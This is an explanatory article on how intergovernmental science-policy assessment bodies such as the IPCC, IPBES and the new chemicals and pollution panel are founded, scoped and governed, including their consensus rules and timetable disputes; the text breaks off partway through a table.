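# How intergovernmental science-policy assessment bodies are funded, scoped and evaluated

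## What an intergovernmental assessment body is

An intergovernmental assessment body is a standing organisation through which governments commission expert summaries of what research has and has not established on a subject where policy is in dispute. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) set up in 1988. Governments later adapted the model for nature, with the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012, and for pollution, with the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution (ISP-CWP) in 2025. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on artificial intelligence, but its design differs enough from the others that calling it "intergovernmental" requires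 some care.

### Assessment, research, advice and negotiation

An assessment is a structured expert judgement of existing research, made to inform decisions. The IPBES (2018) guide for authors describes the work as review, synthesis, analysis and expert judgement of available knowledge, and rules out new primary research. A plain literature review lacks the expert judgement. Under the IPCC's (2013) report procedures, authors express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary, choosing terms mainly by the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement in the literature. They must also identify competing views with significant scientific support. When studies disagree, a minister's adviser can then see how far to trust each conclusion.

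Assessment and research overlap slightly. IPBES lets its authors re-analyse data and models to answer specific questions. The IPCC also produces methodology reports, which are practical guidelines for compiling national greenhouse gas inventories and are more like manuals than assessments of the literature.

Assessment also differs from advice that recommends a course of action. Assessments are usually described as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The IPCC (2024) explains that authors may present projections under different scenarios and discuss what each response would imply, but they do not tell policymakers what to do. The United Kingdom's Climate Change Committee, by contrast, is a statutory adviser that recommends the level of each national carbon budget. In practice, the line between assessment and recommendation is hard to hold. In February 2026 IPBES members approved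 a report on business and biodiversity, and one of its messages is that all businesses have a responsibility to address their impacts on nature. Evidence that a firm damages a wetland does not by itself establish that the firm ought to pay. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026), a record of the meeting by a service that covers UN environmental talks, delegates disagreed over how far businesses' responsibility was a matter for society to decide.

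Assessment also differs from negotiation, in which governments bargain over what each will do. Parties to the UN climate convention draw on IPCC reports, but they take on commitments in their own meetings. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025) records that UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, reminded the governments founding the chemicals panel that it was not a treaty and would impose no obligations. For AI, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for a panel to carry out assessments and a separate annual Global Dialogue for discussion among governments and others. Assessment and negotiation overlap most when government delegates go through a report's summary line by line and bargain over its wording.

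### What makes a body intergovernmental

A body can be called intergovernmental because governments are its members, appoint the people who do its work, or approve its text. The IPCC is intergovernmental in all three senses, though less completely than its name suggests.

The IPCC's members are countries. Every state that belongs to the WMO or the UN is a member, 195 in all, and "the Panel" strictly means their delegates. The scientists who write the reports are not members. IPBES and the chemicals panel also have states as members, but those states have to join and can leave. At the February 2026 meeting, the IPBES chair noted that the United States had announced its intention to withdraw. The IPCC is not an international organisation in the legal sense, even though its members are states. It has no legal personality and its rules are not treaties, as the legal scholar Olivier Leclerc points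 out in *Procedures*.

Governments strongly influence appointments but do not control them. They elect the IPCC's officers and, along with observer organisations, nominate authors. The elected officers of each working group choose among the nominees and may add experts known through their publications. Under the IPBES guide, governments should have nominated 80% of the selected experts, and organisations the other 20%.

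Governments' most distinctive power is approval. In both the IPCC and IPBES, they approve the summary for policymakers line by line and accept the underlying chapters as a whole.

### The main bodies and where they came from

The IPCC began with very little procedure. WMO and UNEP founded it in 1988, and the General Assembly endorsed it the same year. At its first session that November, delegates created three working groups and dealt with the rest briefly in the minutes. Leclerc traces how the Panel's rules grew from a twelve-point text in 1991 to several dozen pages today, with much of the growth coming in response to attacks. In 1996 several American scientists, backed by industry pressure groups, accused the second assessment's authors of breaking the rules and weakening sceptical views. The Panel responded by creating review editors, who check that authors deal properly with reviewers'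 comments. It added more rules in 2010, after critics exposed a gross error about the melting of Himalayan glaciers. The IPCC completed its sixth assessment in March 2023 and began its seventh cycle that July.

IPBES took much longer to found. Its forerunner was the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a one-off appraisal of the world's ecosystems that ran from 2001 to 2005. A conference in Paris in January 2005 proposed consultations on a permanent mechanism. Regional consultations lasted until 2007, and three intergovernmental meetings followed between 2008 and 2010. The General Assembly then asked UNEP to get the platform running, and governments formally established it in Panama City in April 2012. Its first work programme, for 2014–2018, produced eight assessments, including one on pollinators, four on world regions and a global one in 2019. The drafters of its rules used the IPCC's rules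 as a reference but, as Leclerc notes, added a fast-track procedure that the IPCC lacks.

The IPBES figure in the table is the count the Earth Negotiations Bulletin gave in February 2026. The chemicals panel figure comes from Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) coverage of the panel's first plenary that month. The last three rows are for contrast.

| Body | Founded | Parent organisation | Members | Main product |
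|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (climate change) | 1988 | WMO and UNEP | 195 states | Full assessments every five to seven years; special and methodology reports |
| IPBES (biodiversity) | 2012 | None; four UN agencies are partners | 153 states | Global, regional, thematic and methodological assessments |
| ISP-CWP (chemicals, waste, pollution) | 2025 | None; UNEP provides the secretariat | 122 states | Assessments, still to come in February 2026 |
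| UN scientific panel on AI | 2025 | UN General Assembly | 40 individual experts | Annual summary report and thematic briefs |
| UNSCEAR (UN scientific committee on atomic radiation) | 1955 | UN General Assembly | 31 states, which send scientists | Reports on levels and effects of radiation |
| Montreal Protocol assessment panels (ozone layer) | 1989 | The treaty's Meeting of the Parties | Individual experts | Assessments every four years; answers to parties' requests |
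| Global Environment Outlook | 1995 | UNEP | No standing membership; new author teams for each edition | Seven global reports between 1997 and 2025 |

The Global Environment Outlook is really a series of reports that UNEP runs, and calling it a "body" stretches the term.

### The usual parts

The plenary, the meeting of all member governments, is the highest body. In the IPCC it meets at least once a year and works by consensus. It decides the budget, the work programme, the outline of each report and the rules, and it elects the officers.

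Between plenaries, a small elected group called the bureau steers the work. Governments elect the IPCC's 34 bureau members for a whole assessment cycle, and the IPCC does not pay them. They are scientists who handle both the science and a good deal of the management. IPBES splits these jobs between its bureau, which handles policy and administration, and a Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which oversees the science and selects the authors. The chemicals panel has copied this split with its Interdisciplinary Expert Committee.

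Volunteer authors write the assessment. IPBES expects a lead author to give 15% of their working time, a coordinating lead author (who is responsible for a whole chapter) 20%, and a co-chair 25 to 30%. Lead authors can bring in contributing authors to provide specific text or data. Any expert who registers can comment on a draft.

The permanent staff is small. A secretariat organises the meetings and keeps the records. The IPCC's secretariat works from the WMO building in Geneva, and IPBES has its own in Bonn. Technical support units, which are small teams attached to a group of authors, help produce the reports. They are usually based elsewhere. France hosts the unit for the IPCC's working group on physical science, and that unit has a satellite office in China. An older IPCC *Structure* page describes the traditional arrangement, in which the government of the developed-country co-chair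 hosts and financially supports the unit.

An assessment body is mostly a set of rules for organising people whose salaries are paid by other institutions. Its money goes through a trust fund, an account that a UN organisation holds on its behalf. In March 2026 the IPCC said that its trust fund relies entirely on voluntary contributions from member governments and is the main means by which delegates and scientists from developing countries take part.

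### One report, from request to publication

The IPBES report on business and biodiversity shows the whole sequence. The general procedure below is from the platform's 2018 guide, and the dates are from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

1. **Request.** Governments and other interested groups send the secretariat proposals for topics, with reasons why the matter is urgent and whether enough literature exists. The expert panel and the bureau rank them, and the plenary decides. Business and biodiversity entered the work programme that governments adopted in Paris in May 2019.
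2. **Scoping.** Experts draft a document that covers the policy questions, chapter outlines, methods, timetable and cost. Governments examine it paragraph by paragraph. They approved this one in Bonn in July 2022.
3. **Choice of authors.** The IPBES chair calls for nominations, candidates declare their interests, and the expert panel selects a team with a balance of disciplines, regions and gender. Three co-chairs led this assessment.
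4. **Drafting.** The authors meet, divide up the chapters and write an outline and rough drafts, which they review among themselves before showing them to anyone else.
5. **Review.** Outside experts and governments comment on successive drafts. The authors of the business report had more than 6,000 comments to answer.
6. **Approval and acceptance.** Delegates met in Manchester in February 2026 and worked on the summary from Tuesday to Saturday, with several evening sessions. On Sunday 8 February the plenary approved it and accepted the chapters.
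7. **Publication and use.** Authors correct the chapters where the approved summary requires it, and the platform publishes both. The summary has ten key messages, which were ready in all the official UN languages on the day of approval. The rest existed only in English at that point, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Niger complained about it.

The work took six years and nine months from the adoption of the work programme, and just over three and a half years from the approval of the scope.

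The IPCC follows much the same process. Experts alone review the first draft, normally for eight weeks, and then governments and experts review the second for at least eight weeks. The IPCC holds its scoping meeting before it decides whether to produce a report. In March 2009, for example, more than 100 experts from 51 countries met in Oslo to advise on a possible special report on extreme events and disasters. The IPCC decided to go ahead at a plenary in Antalya the following month.

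### Two hard cases

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, has three expert panels: one on the science, one on environmental effects, and one on technology and economics. The reports they produce every four years are assessments under any definition. The work done between reports, when treaty parties put direct questions to the technology panel, is harder to classify as assessment. For example, if a country wants to keep using methyl bromide, a soil fumigant that the treaty controls, a specialist committee examines the application and recommends a quantity, and the parties then decide.

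An answer to a direct question can still be an assessment. The IPCC also takes requests from treaty parties, and its procedures allow the conference of the climate convention to ask for a technical paper on a given topic. A recommended tonnage looks more like prescription, but the committee's task is to judge whether an application meets criteria for an exemption that the parties had already settled, including the absence of any workable alternative. The committee is applying expert judgement of existing evidence to a goal that others have chosen, which belongs at the edge of assessment. This suggests that a better test of "prescriptive" is whether experts or governments chose the goal, rather than whether a text contains the word "recommend". The panels fit the other half of the definition less well, because their members are individuals and no government approves the wording. They are expert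 bodies that serve the treaty's own intergovernmental meeting.

The UN panel on AI is harder to classify because governments appoint its members but have no formal control over the text of its report. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Nominations from states receive "due consideration" but have no quota, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Members serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear its views up to twice a year, and they present a report to the Global Dialogue once a year. The founding resolution does not provide for governments to approve, adopt or accept that report.

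*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a Tech Policy Press commentary on the panel's first product, says it is unclear whether states filter the panel's text as they do at the IPCC. The resolution contains no procedure for line-by-line approval, so states have no formal way to filter the text like that. Whether governments press members privately cannot be determined from the resolution.

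A body can still be an intergovernmental assessment body if governments do not approve its reports. The IPCC's own technical papers go through government review, but their lead authors finalise them in consultation with the bureau, which acts as an editorial board, and the Panel never accepts or approves them. The AI panel still differs considerably from the IPCC, because its reports normally go without government approval and its members are individuals rather than governments. It is best described as an expert panel with an intergovernmental mandate and appointment process. Governments that dislike one of its findings can truthfully say they never agreed to it, which is much harder for a government whose delegates took part in approving an IPCC summary.

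The *International AI Safety Report*, a separate exercise that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, is even further from the model of an intergovernmental assessment body. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) page describes an advisory panel of nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Governments nominate people to advise the report's chair on its content, but do not appoint the authors.

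## Mandates and founding rules

A mandate is what a body's founding text authorises it to do, for whom and within what limits. Rules of procedure set out how members take decisions, elect officers and admit observers. A work programme is the agreed list of products and activities for a period, with dates and a budget. The three are easy to confuse because a new body needs all of them before it can publish anything, and diplomats often negotiate them in the same week.

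The chemicals panel received its mandate before governments had agreed its rules of procedure or work programme. The mandate dates from 20 June 2025, when governments meeting in Punta del Este, Uruguay, adopted a "foundational document". In a separate decision, they forwarded draft rules of procedure to the panel's first plenary for possible adoption. They also drafted a process for choosing a work programme, but the draft still contained square brackets, which in UN negotiations mark words that delegates have not agreed. In November 2026 the programme was "yet to be determined", according to Geneva Environment Network's *Science for Delivering the Global Framework on Chemicals* (2026), a notice for a scientific event. The panel therefore has authority to assess mercury pollution, for example, but its members have no adopted rules for commissioning the assessment and no work programme that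 includes one.

Founding provisions and rules of procedure sometimes overlap. Founding texts often contain "operating principles". Geneva Environment Network's *Operating Principles* (2023), a set of slides about the then-planned chemicals panel, describes these as shared priorities and values that more detailed rules accompany. One of the panel's principles is "upholding consensus in decision making", which is really a rule of procedure. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 3 February 2026* (2026) shows delegates discussing whether the foundational document should prevail if it conflicts with the rules. The IPCC covers both its role and how it takes decisions in one text, the Principles Governing IPCC Work. The Panel is supposed to review its principles and procedures every five years, but in March 2026 it postponed the review to later sessions, according to an IPCC announcement.

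The distinction matters most when someone proposes a change. A plenary expects to replace its work programme every few years. Amending the chemicals panel's draft rules would require consensus, and changing the mandate would reopen negotiations over the terms on which governments joined.

### What three founding texts authorise

The IPCC has the narrowest mandate of the three environmental panels, with one function and one subject. Its principles direct it to assess the scientific, technical and socio-economic information relevant to human-caused climate change, its impacts, and the options for limiting it or adapting to it. The IPCC press office goes further and says the purpose includes putting forward "adaptation and mitigation strategies", but the principles refer to options and require reports to be neutral with respect to policy.

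IPBES has four functions. It assesses knowledge about nature. It supports policy, chiefly by identifying tools and methods that officials can use. It builds capacity by helping people and institutions, especially in developing countries, to produce and use this kind of knowledge. It also identifies gaps in knowledge and encourages others to fill them.

The chemicals panel's negotiators took a similar line. A drafting note by UNEP records their preference for an objective that was "short yet broad", much like that of IPBES. The result, as the panel's interim secretariat reported it in the Minamata Convention's *Update on the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution* (2025), is to strengthen the link between science and policy so as to contribute to the sound management of chemicals and waste and to pollution prevention. Five functions follow:

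- scanning the horizon for issues that policymakers should know about and, where possible, proposing evidence-based options;
- assessing current issues and identifying options, in particular for issues relevant to developing countries;
- providing up-to-date information, identifying research gaps and explaining findings to different audiences;
- helping countries, especially developing ones, that are looking for scientific information;
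- building capacity as part of all the other work.

Horizon scanning does not fit easily into an assessment. IPBES asks whether enough literature exists before it takes up a topic, and a newly noticed pollutant usually has little. Most of the 350,000 chemicals in use have little or no safety data, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026). The panel will probably need shorter, more tentative products for horizon scanning.

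The intended users also differ. The IPCC's obvious user is the UN climate convention, and IPBES serves several biodiversity treaties. Chemicals policy is more scattered. It has separate treaties on hazardous waste, trade in dangerous chemicals, persistent pollutants and mercury, as well as a voluntary global framework, and health ministries play a large role. The chemicals panel's plenary may take requests from treaty bodies, but it has not yet adopted the procedures for doing so.

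The words "for the protection of human health and the environment" are in brackets in the pollution panel's mandate, which means that governments founded the panel without agreeing to include them. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a health purpose would involve health officials more in environmental questions and put more pressure on the petrochemical industry. Inger Andersen, UNEP's head, reminded delegates that bracketed text had been adopted before.

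### "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive"

All three bodies work under some version of this phrase, and General Assembly resolution 79/325 applies it to the UN panel on AI. Authors may describe the consequences of each choice, but they leave the decision to people with the authority to make it. *A new intergovernmental science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution (ISP-CWP)* (2025), a perspective article from the Royal Society of Chemistry, links this to the political scientist Roger Pielke's idea of the "honest broker", an adviser who sets personal values aside and clarifies the evidence so that others can choose between options.

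Individual sentences illustrate the boundary. Suppose a report compares two ways to reduce children's exposure to lead: banning leaded paint (option A) and removing it from old houses (option B).

"Option A costs less than option B" is a policy-relevant statement, and evidence can show whether it is true. But it contains hidden choices, such as whether the costs fall on the state, manufacturers or households, and over how many years the authors add them up. Authors who state those choices keep the comparison policy-relevant. They also need to say how much exposure each option prevents, because a cheaper measure that protects fewer children is not obviously better.

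"Choose A" is prescriptive, so cost data cannot establish it without a premise about what the government ought to want, for example that saving money matters more than reaching the worst-affected homes first.

"To meet their 2035 target, governments must adopt A" is a factual claim about means and ends, although it sounds like an order. It is acceptable if governments set that target themselves and no other route would reach it. The second condition is hard to establish, and an author cannot do so by examining only two options.

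"A is the best option" has no fixed meaning without a stated criterion, such as preventing the most cases per dollar. "A is the fairest option" is harder to make precise because people disagree about what fairness requires. A report could set out how A and B rank under several common principles of fairness without concluding which is fairest.

A report can steer readers without containing a single prescriptive sentence. If it estimates the costs of options A and B correctly but leaves out a workable option C, it may influence the decision more than an open recommendation would. Checking for prescription therefore means checking the list of options as well as the wording of each sentence.

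Governments also bargain over the phrase "without being policy prescriptive". In Punta del Este, two delegations wanted it added to the chemicals panel's objective and several others opposed this, so it stands there in brackets. The same limit appears without brackets in the panel's operating principles and founding decision. Adding it to the objective would therefore hardly have changed what the panel may do, though it would have given governments another sentence to quote against findings they disliked.

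Even scientists who support the limit find it hard to keep to. The Royal Society of Chemistry article endorses it but also looks forward to the panel's expert committee making "impactful recommendations for innovative policy and technological solutions".

### How much a mandate should cover

The argument for a broad mandate is that, if the purpose is better decisions, a body that only writes reports may mainly reach the governments that need it least. A ministry without a toxicologist may get little from a thousand pages on toxic chemicals, however good they are. Delegates to the chemicals talks accepted this reasoning in early 2023, when they added capacity building to the panel's planned functions. At the founding meeting, South Africa called capacity building the panel's main function.

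Norway told the same meeting that other panels' reports had given its policymakers the knowledge to act on issues such as pollinators. That is some evidence that reports can be enough, but Norway is rich and has plenty of its own experts, so its experience is weak evidence about the countries the broad-mandate argument concerns. A better reply is that other organisations can do the training. UNEP, the World Health Organization and the treaty secretariats already give countries technical help, and avoiding duplication is one of the chemicals panel's own principles. Even with its single function, the IPCC pays for developing-country scientists to take part.

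The main argument for a narrow mandate is that money and time are limited. The chemicals panel will depend on voluntary contributions, and its plenary will have to divide a limited budget among five functions. The same volunteer experts and the same week of government meetings must also serve every function. IPBES has delivered its four functions unevenly, as one would expect when a mandate includes more work than the budget can cover.

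Supporters of broad mandates can answer that a body doesn't have to carry out every function in its mandate at once, because the work programme sets what it actually does. Members can leave a function idle for a few years and take it up when funds allow, whereas adding a missing function later means renegotiating the founding text. This is a good argument, but it understates the political difficulty of leaving a function idle, because any member can point to the mandate and ask why the function hasn't been funded. Many developing countries supported the chemicals panel largely because of capacity building, so the panel would lose some support if it left that function idle.

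A broad mandate with a short first work programme seems the best available combination. The chemicals panel's wording allows this, because building capacity "into all functions" can mean as little as including early-career scientists in author teams. But an activity spread across all functions has no budget line of its own, and members will find it hard to tell whether anyone is doing it.

### Consensus and voting

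Consensus means that a body adopts a decision without a vote because no member formally objects. This is a weaker requirement than unanimity, which needs every member to say yes. A government that dislikes a text can put its reservation on record and let the decision pass, as the United States did in Punta del Este over the word "gender". But a single objector can block a decision, and no majority, however large, can override the objection unless the rules allow a vote.

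Some delegates at Punta del Este wanted to allow voting as a last resort, so that no member could use consensus as a veto. Many refused to allow it on matters of substance, and one argued that voting on science would undermine the panel's legitimacy. This objection is strong for scientific findings, because a majority vote that lead exposure harms children would add nothing to the evidence, and the losing side could disown the result. The objection is much weaker for meeting dates, premises and elections, which have no scientific content.

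The compromise roughly followed that difference. Draft rule 35 requires consensus on substance, rule 36 allows votes on procedure, and rule 49 requires consensus to amend the rules. Parties to the Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals, have operated without a voting rule for substance because they never agreed on one, according to a guide to the treaty by SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment programme. They decide procedural matters by majority.

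Under such a split, members have a reason to dispute whether a question is procedural or substantive. A state that expects to lose a vote will argue that the question is substantive. The location of a secretariat, for example, determines who pays rent and who gets the jobs, but members can also present it as a procedural matter.

Members of an assessment body can still struggle to reach decisions when the rules are settled. Under the IPCC's principles, members are expected to use their best endeavours to reach consensus, and procedural questions that remain unresolved are referred to the WMO's General Regulations. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports that members took months to agree the 2027 budget, until 4 December 2026, and again postponed the timetable for their main reports.

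### The chemicals panel's first plenary

The panel had 127 members on 30 January 2026, according to Andersen in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 2 February 2026* (2026), and more states can still join. Sources disagree about how many members attended the first plenary. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted participants from 127, while the Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* (2026) gives 115.

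Members met in Geneva from 2 to 6 February 2026. At a minimum, they needed to elect a chair and bureau, adopt rules of procedure, choose a seat for the secretariat, set up a trust fund and authorise work between sessions. They completed none of these tasks in full. They never adopted an agenda, and some delegates asked how they could close a meeting that had not formally opened.

The trouble began on the first morning, when Andersen, chairing until members elected someone, led a long debate on whether to use the rules of the UN Environment Assembly, UNEP's governing body, until the panel had its own. Members agreed to use only the rule on elections, and only to elect the chair, Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez of Chile. On Wednesday they used it again to elect seven vice-chairs from four of the five UN regional groups. The chair and vice-chairs make up 80% of the bureau. In each case the region had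 put forward no more candidates than it had seats.

The Eastern European group had rival candidates for a seat. The Environment Assembly's rules would have let the plenary choose between them by vote, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that Russia firmly opposed a vote that its nominee could lose. Russia wanted the panel to adopt its own rules first. Those rules did not yet say whether the plenary could vote on a contested seat, and a few members found such votes unacceptable.

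Members went through all 50 draft rules once by Tuesday. By Friday they had agreed on 12 of them in a second reading.

| Rule | Positions | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau elections | Let the plenary vote when a region has more candidates than seats, or rule this out | Who fills the Eastern European seats |
| Observers | Simple accreditation, or approval by states; one suggestion required two-thirds of members to agree before an observer could speak | How far scientists and campaign groups can contribute |
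| Ordinary sessions | Every year, or every two years | How quickly members can order and approve work |
| Extraordinary sessions | Allow them, or leave them out as unnecessary | Whether members can respond to something unforeseen |
| Public access | Open meetings, or an option to meet in private | Whether outsiders can follow the work, possibly including that of expert bodies |
| Credentials | Signature by a head of state or foreign minister, or by another national authority | How easily a government can send a delegate |
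| Seat of the secretariat | Decide by simple majority, or have no such rule | Nairobi or Geneva |

Several of these reopened matters that the foundational document had largely settled. That document already makes most organisations with UN accreditation eligible as observers unless a third of members object. IPEN, an international network of groups that campaign against toxic pollutants, had asked governments to copy the agreed wording into the rules. Meanwhile, members never properly discussed the rules for the Interdisciplinary Expert Committee, although it will oversee the science and its independence will depend heavily on those rules.

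On Thursday Colombia moved that the plenary apply the Environment Assembly's rules for that session only. If members did not agree, Colombia wanted a vote under the decision rules agreed in 2025. Many members supported the motion. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Asia-Pacific group, opposed it, as did Russia, Brazil, Argentina and several others. The chair ruled that the plenary would consider it. Delegates then raised a series of heated points of order and disagreed over whether points of order could exist in a meeting without rules. Colombia suspended the motion on Friday.

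Draft rule 36 would have allowed a vote on a procedural motion, but members had not adopted the draft rules, and adopting them required the agreement that the vote was meant to replace. The same problem blocked the trust fund. On Friday evening the chair offered a one-paragraph decision that only established the fund. Russia, Saudi Arabia and India would not accept it after hearing that they would have to adopt it under the Environment Assembly's rules.

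Opponents of borrowed rules argued reasonably that a new panel should adopt its own rules before it starts work. But nobody objected in June 2025 when the meeting that founded the panel used those same borrowed rules. The contested seat explains much of the change in Russia's position, but not the objections from Brazil and India, since neither had a candidate in that region. Their objections could reflect a general wish to keep a veto or sincere concern about setting a precedent. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin left open whether the cause was geopolitics, economic interests or a desire to hold back pollution science, and the public record does not settle the question.

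Other negotiations have found ways round the same obstacle. SAICM's *Rules of procedure of the International Conference on Chemicals Management* (2016) records that an earlier chemicals conference adopted all its rules except one paragraph. Negotiators of the planned plastics treaty have applied draft rules provisionally since their first session, though UNEP's *Rules of Procedure* records that they dispute whether this covers the rule on voting. The chemicals panel could copy either method. Neither would fill the Eastern European seats, but either would at least let members open a trust fund and start planning work while they argued.

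They have instead kept negotiating the rules. The chair called an informal technical meeting in Bangkok from 1 to 3 October 2026. The United Nations invited each member and the European Union to nominate up to two experts, and ninety members took part, according to the Geneva Environment Network. Because the meeting was informal, it could not adopt anything, but it produced a set of documents, including a paper by the chair and a table comparing the February and October drafts. The interim secretariat posted these on 11 November and scheduled an online briefing for 14 December on the results and how to resume the first session. As of early December 2026, the session had not resumed. In February, one observer had suggested 2030 as a "very ambitious" date for the panel's first assessments, assuming the plenary met every year.

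## Scope, work programmes and timetables

The chemicals panel has not yet reached the scoping stage, when a body decides an assessment's coverage, outline, dates and cost before authors start writing. The IPCC and IPBES have done this many times, and until recently the dates were easy to agree. IPCC members agreed the work plans for their fifth and sixth assessments with little difficulty, but for the seventh they have failed at six sessions in a row to decide when the three main reports should appear.

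### How the IPCC scopes a report

IPCC members opened the seventh assessment cycle in July 2023 by electing a new bureau. In Istanbul the following January, they decided to produce the usual three main reports, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (ways to cut emissions), followed by a synthesis. They also ordered a special report on cities and two methodology reports. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, told the Hindustan Times that each report would have a cut-off date for literature (*IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*). Research that misses the date can go into a later assessment.

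The scoping meeting for the main reports took place in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024. According to Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*, Bureau members and selected scientists drafted the outlines there. They took them to a plenary in Hangzhou, China, two months later. An outline lists the chapters and the topics within each, so a government that wants a subject covered has to get it included at this stage. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) quotes Skea as saying that the talks "had some of the quality of an approval session". Delegates approved all three outlines, so the nomination of authors could begin.

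Lead authors for the three reports first met together in Paris in December 2025, at a meeting that drew 650 people, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026). By then, 29 months of the cycle had passed. The working groups' co-chairs prefer a timetable that would leave 33 months between that meeting and the last approval session. If the authors are short of time, it is therefore partly because of how long governments and officers took over the earlier steps.

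Governments can also use an outline to keep a subject out of a report. In Hangzhou they could not agree on a methodology report about carbon dioxide removal, largely because one proposed section covered removal from oceans, lakes and rivers. France, Germany and Antigua and Barbuda were among those who questioned whether the marine techniques were effective, legal or environmentally safe. Saudi Arabia wanted the report to cover every technology that experts recognise. In Lima in October 2025 members dropped the section and agreed to hold an expert meeting on two of the techniques instead.

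Supporters and opponents of the section both had a fair point. A method for counting tonnes of carbon does not imply that the activity is safe, and people who write a counting manual are poorly placed to judge safety. But an approved method makes it easier for a country to claim credit for a removal, so the section could have encouraged the activity before anyone had settled whether it does harm.

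### How IPBES chooses and scopes a topic

The IPCC's three main subjects stay the same from one cycle to the next, so its members mostly argue about what goes into the expected reports. IPBES members also have to decide which reports to produce, choosing from requests that the expert panel and bureau have ranked.

For a full assessment, the plenary then makes two decisions. It first approves a scoping process, in which experts draft a scoping report, and later approves the report itself. The second decision lets governments correct the outline before hundreds of people start work. For the second global assessment of biodiversity, members approved the scoping process in Bonn in September 2023 and the scoping report in Windhoek 15 months later, in December 2024. The authors expect to finish in 2028.

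### Cycles, rolling programmes and fast tracks

A fixed assessment cycle commits a body to a set of reports and a leadership team that serves until the reports are complete. A rolling work programme lasts longer, and members can add or change items while it runs. IPBES had a closed programme for 2014–2018 and replaced it with a rolling one that runs to 2030. In a fast-track assessment, the plenary orders the work without first reviewing a scoping report at a later session.

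| | Fixed cycle (IPCC) | Rolling programme (IPBES) | Fast track (IPBES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How work enters | Members choose the products near the start of the cycle | Members add topics at successive plenaries | Members order the assessment in one decision |
| Current example | Seventh assessment | Second global assessment | Assessment of spatial planning and ecological connectivity |
| Start and planned end | July 2023 to late 2029 | September 2023 to the second half of 2028 | September 2023 to the second half of 2027 |
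| Review | Experts, then experts and governments, then governments alone | Outside experts and governments comment on successive drafts | Outside review of drafts, with a further government review added in February 2026 |

The two IPBES examples are useful to compare because they began at the same plenary. The fast track saves about a year, though some of that probably comes from the narrower subject. The two fast-track assessments will still need about four years from the decision to start, longer than the business and biodiversity assessment took from the approval of its scope.

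Part of the delay comes from the meeting schedule, because a report cannot be published until governments have met to approve it. The co-chairs of the other fast-track assessment, on monitoring biodiversity, told the February 2026 plenary that they would finish in 2026. But IPBES will not hold another plenary until the second half of 2027, because its bureau thought two sessions in 2026 would be too difficult to organise. Members used the extra time to give governments another review of the summaries and chapters, and asked the bureau and expert panel to examine how the fast track had worked.

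The contents of the IPCC's assessment cycle are more fixed than its length. The first assessment took less than two years from the Panel's founding session, while the sixth took almost seven and a half, from October 2015 to March 2023, according to the dates in Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. The UN's AI panel and the ozone panels report at set intervals, but IPCC members negotiate the dates for each cycle. Because the three main IPCC reports share one timetable, a dispute about one can delay agreement on all three. IPBES members, by contrast, can postpone one topic without affecting the others.

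### Why IPBES started nothing new in February 2026

IPBES members used that freedom at their Manchester plenary. After consulting treaty bodies, members and others, the expert panel and bureau had put pollution, poverty, cities and climate change at the top of the list. Many delegations singled out pollution, but members accepted the panel and bureau's advice not to begin any new assessment.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives several reasons. The platform was short of money, and members wanted governments to make more use of existing assessments. They also wanted time to consider an outside review of the work programme and to rethink how assessment fits with the platform's other functions. Delegates also discussed whether cheaper products, such as synthesis reports and technical papers, could bring old assessments up to date. These products need fewer authors and may not need government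 approval, but delegates debated whether they would have less effect without it.

Members asked for a proposal on future products, including topics and dates, for the plenary in late 2027. This order of work is sensible for a body that doubts whether governments are using its reports, but it will delay new reports by several years. If members chose pollution in late 2027, approved a scoping report a year later and then worked at the pace of the business assessment, the pollution report would appear in about 2032, two years after the current programme ends.

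How much readers lose without a dedicated biodiversity assessment depends on the topic. For cities, governments are due to consider the IPCC's special report on cities and climate change in March 2027, but it will not cover biodiversity in the same depth. For pollution, the obvious alternative is the new chemicals panel, which still has no work programme.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment's dates

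The IPCC's working group co-chairs want governments to approve the physical science report in May 2028, the impacts report in July and the mitigation report in September. All three would then be ready before COP33, the UN climate summit in November 2028, where governments will complete the second global stocktake. In each stocktake, held every five years under the Paris Agreement, governments review the world's collective progress on climate change. The first ended in Dubai in 2023, where governments invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with later stocktakes.

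Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning* notes that IPCC members had been discussing since 2017 how to fit assessments that take about seven years to a stocktake held every five. A task group on the question finished in 2020 without a solution that members would accept.

In past cycles, members took between seven months and just under two years from the start of the cycle to agree its dates. In the current cycle, they have spent nearly three and a half years.

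| Session | Proposal or question | Result on the main reports |
|---|---|---|
| Istanbul, January 2024 | Finish all three in time for the 2028 stocktake | No dates, but a synthesis due by late 2029 |
| Sofia, summer 2024 | Options including completion by June 2028 | No dates |
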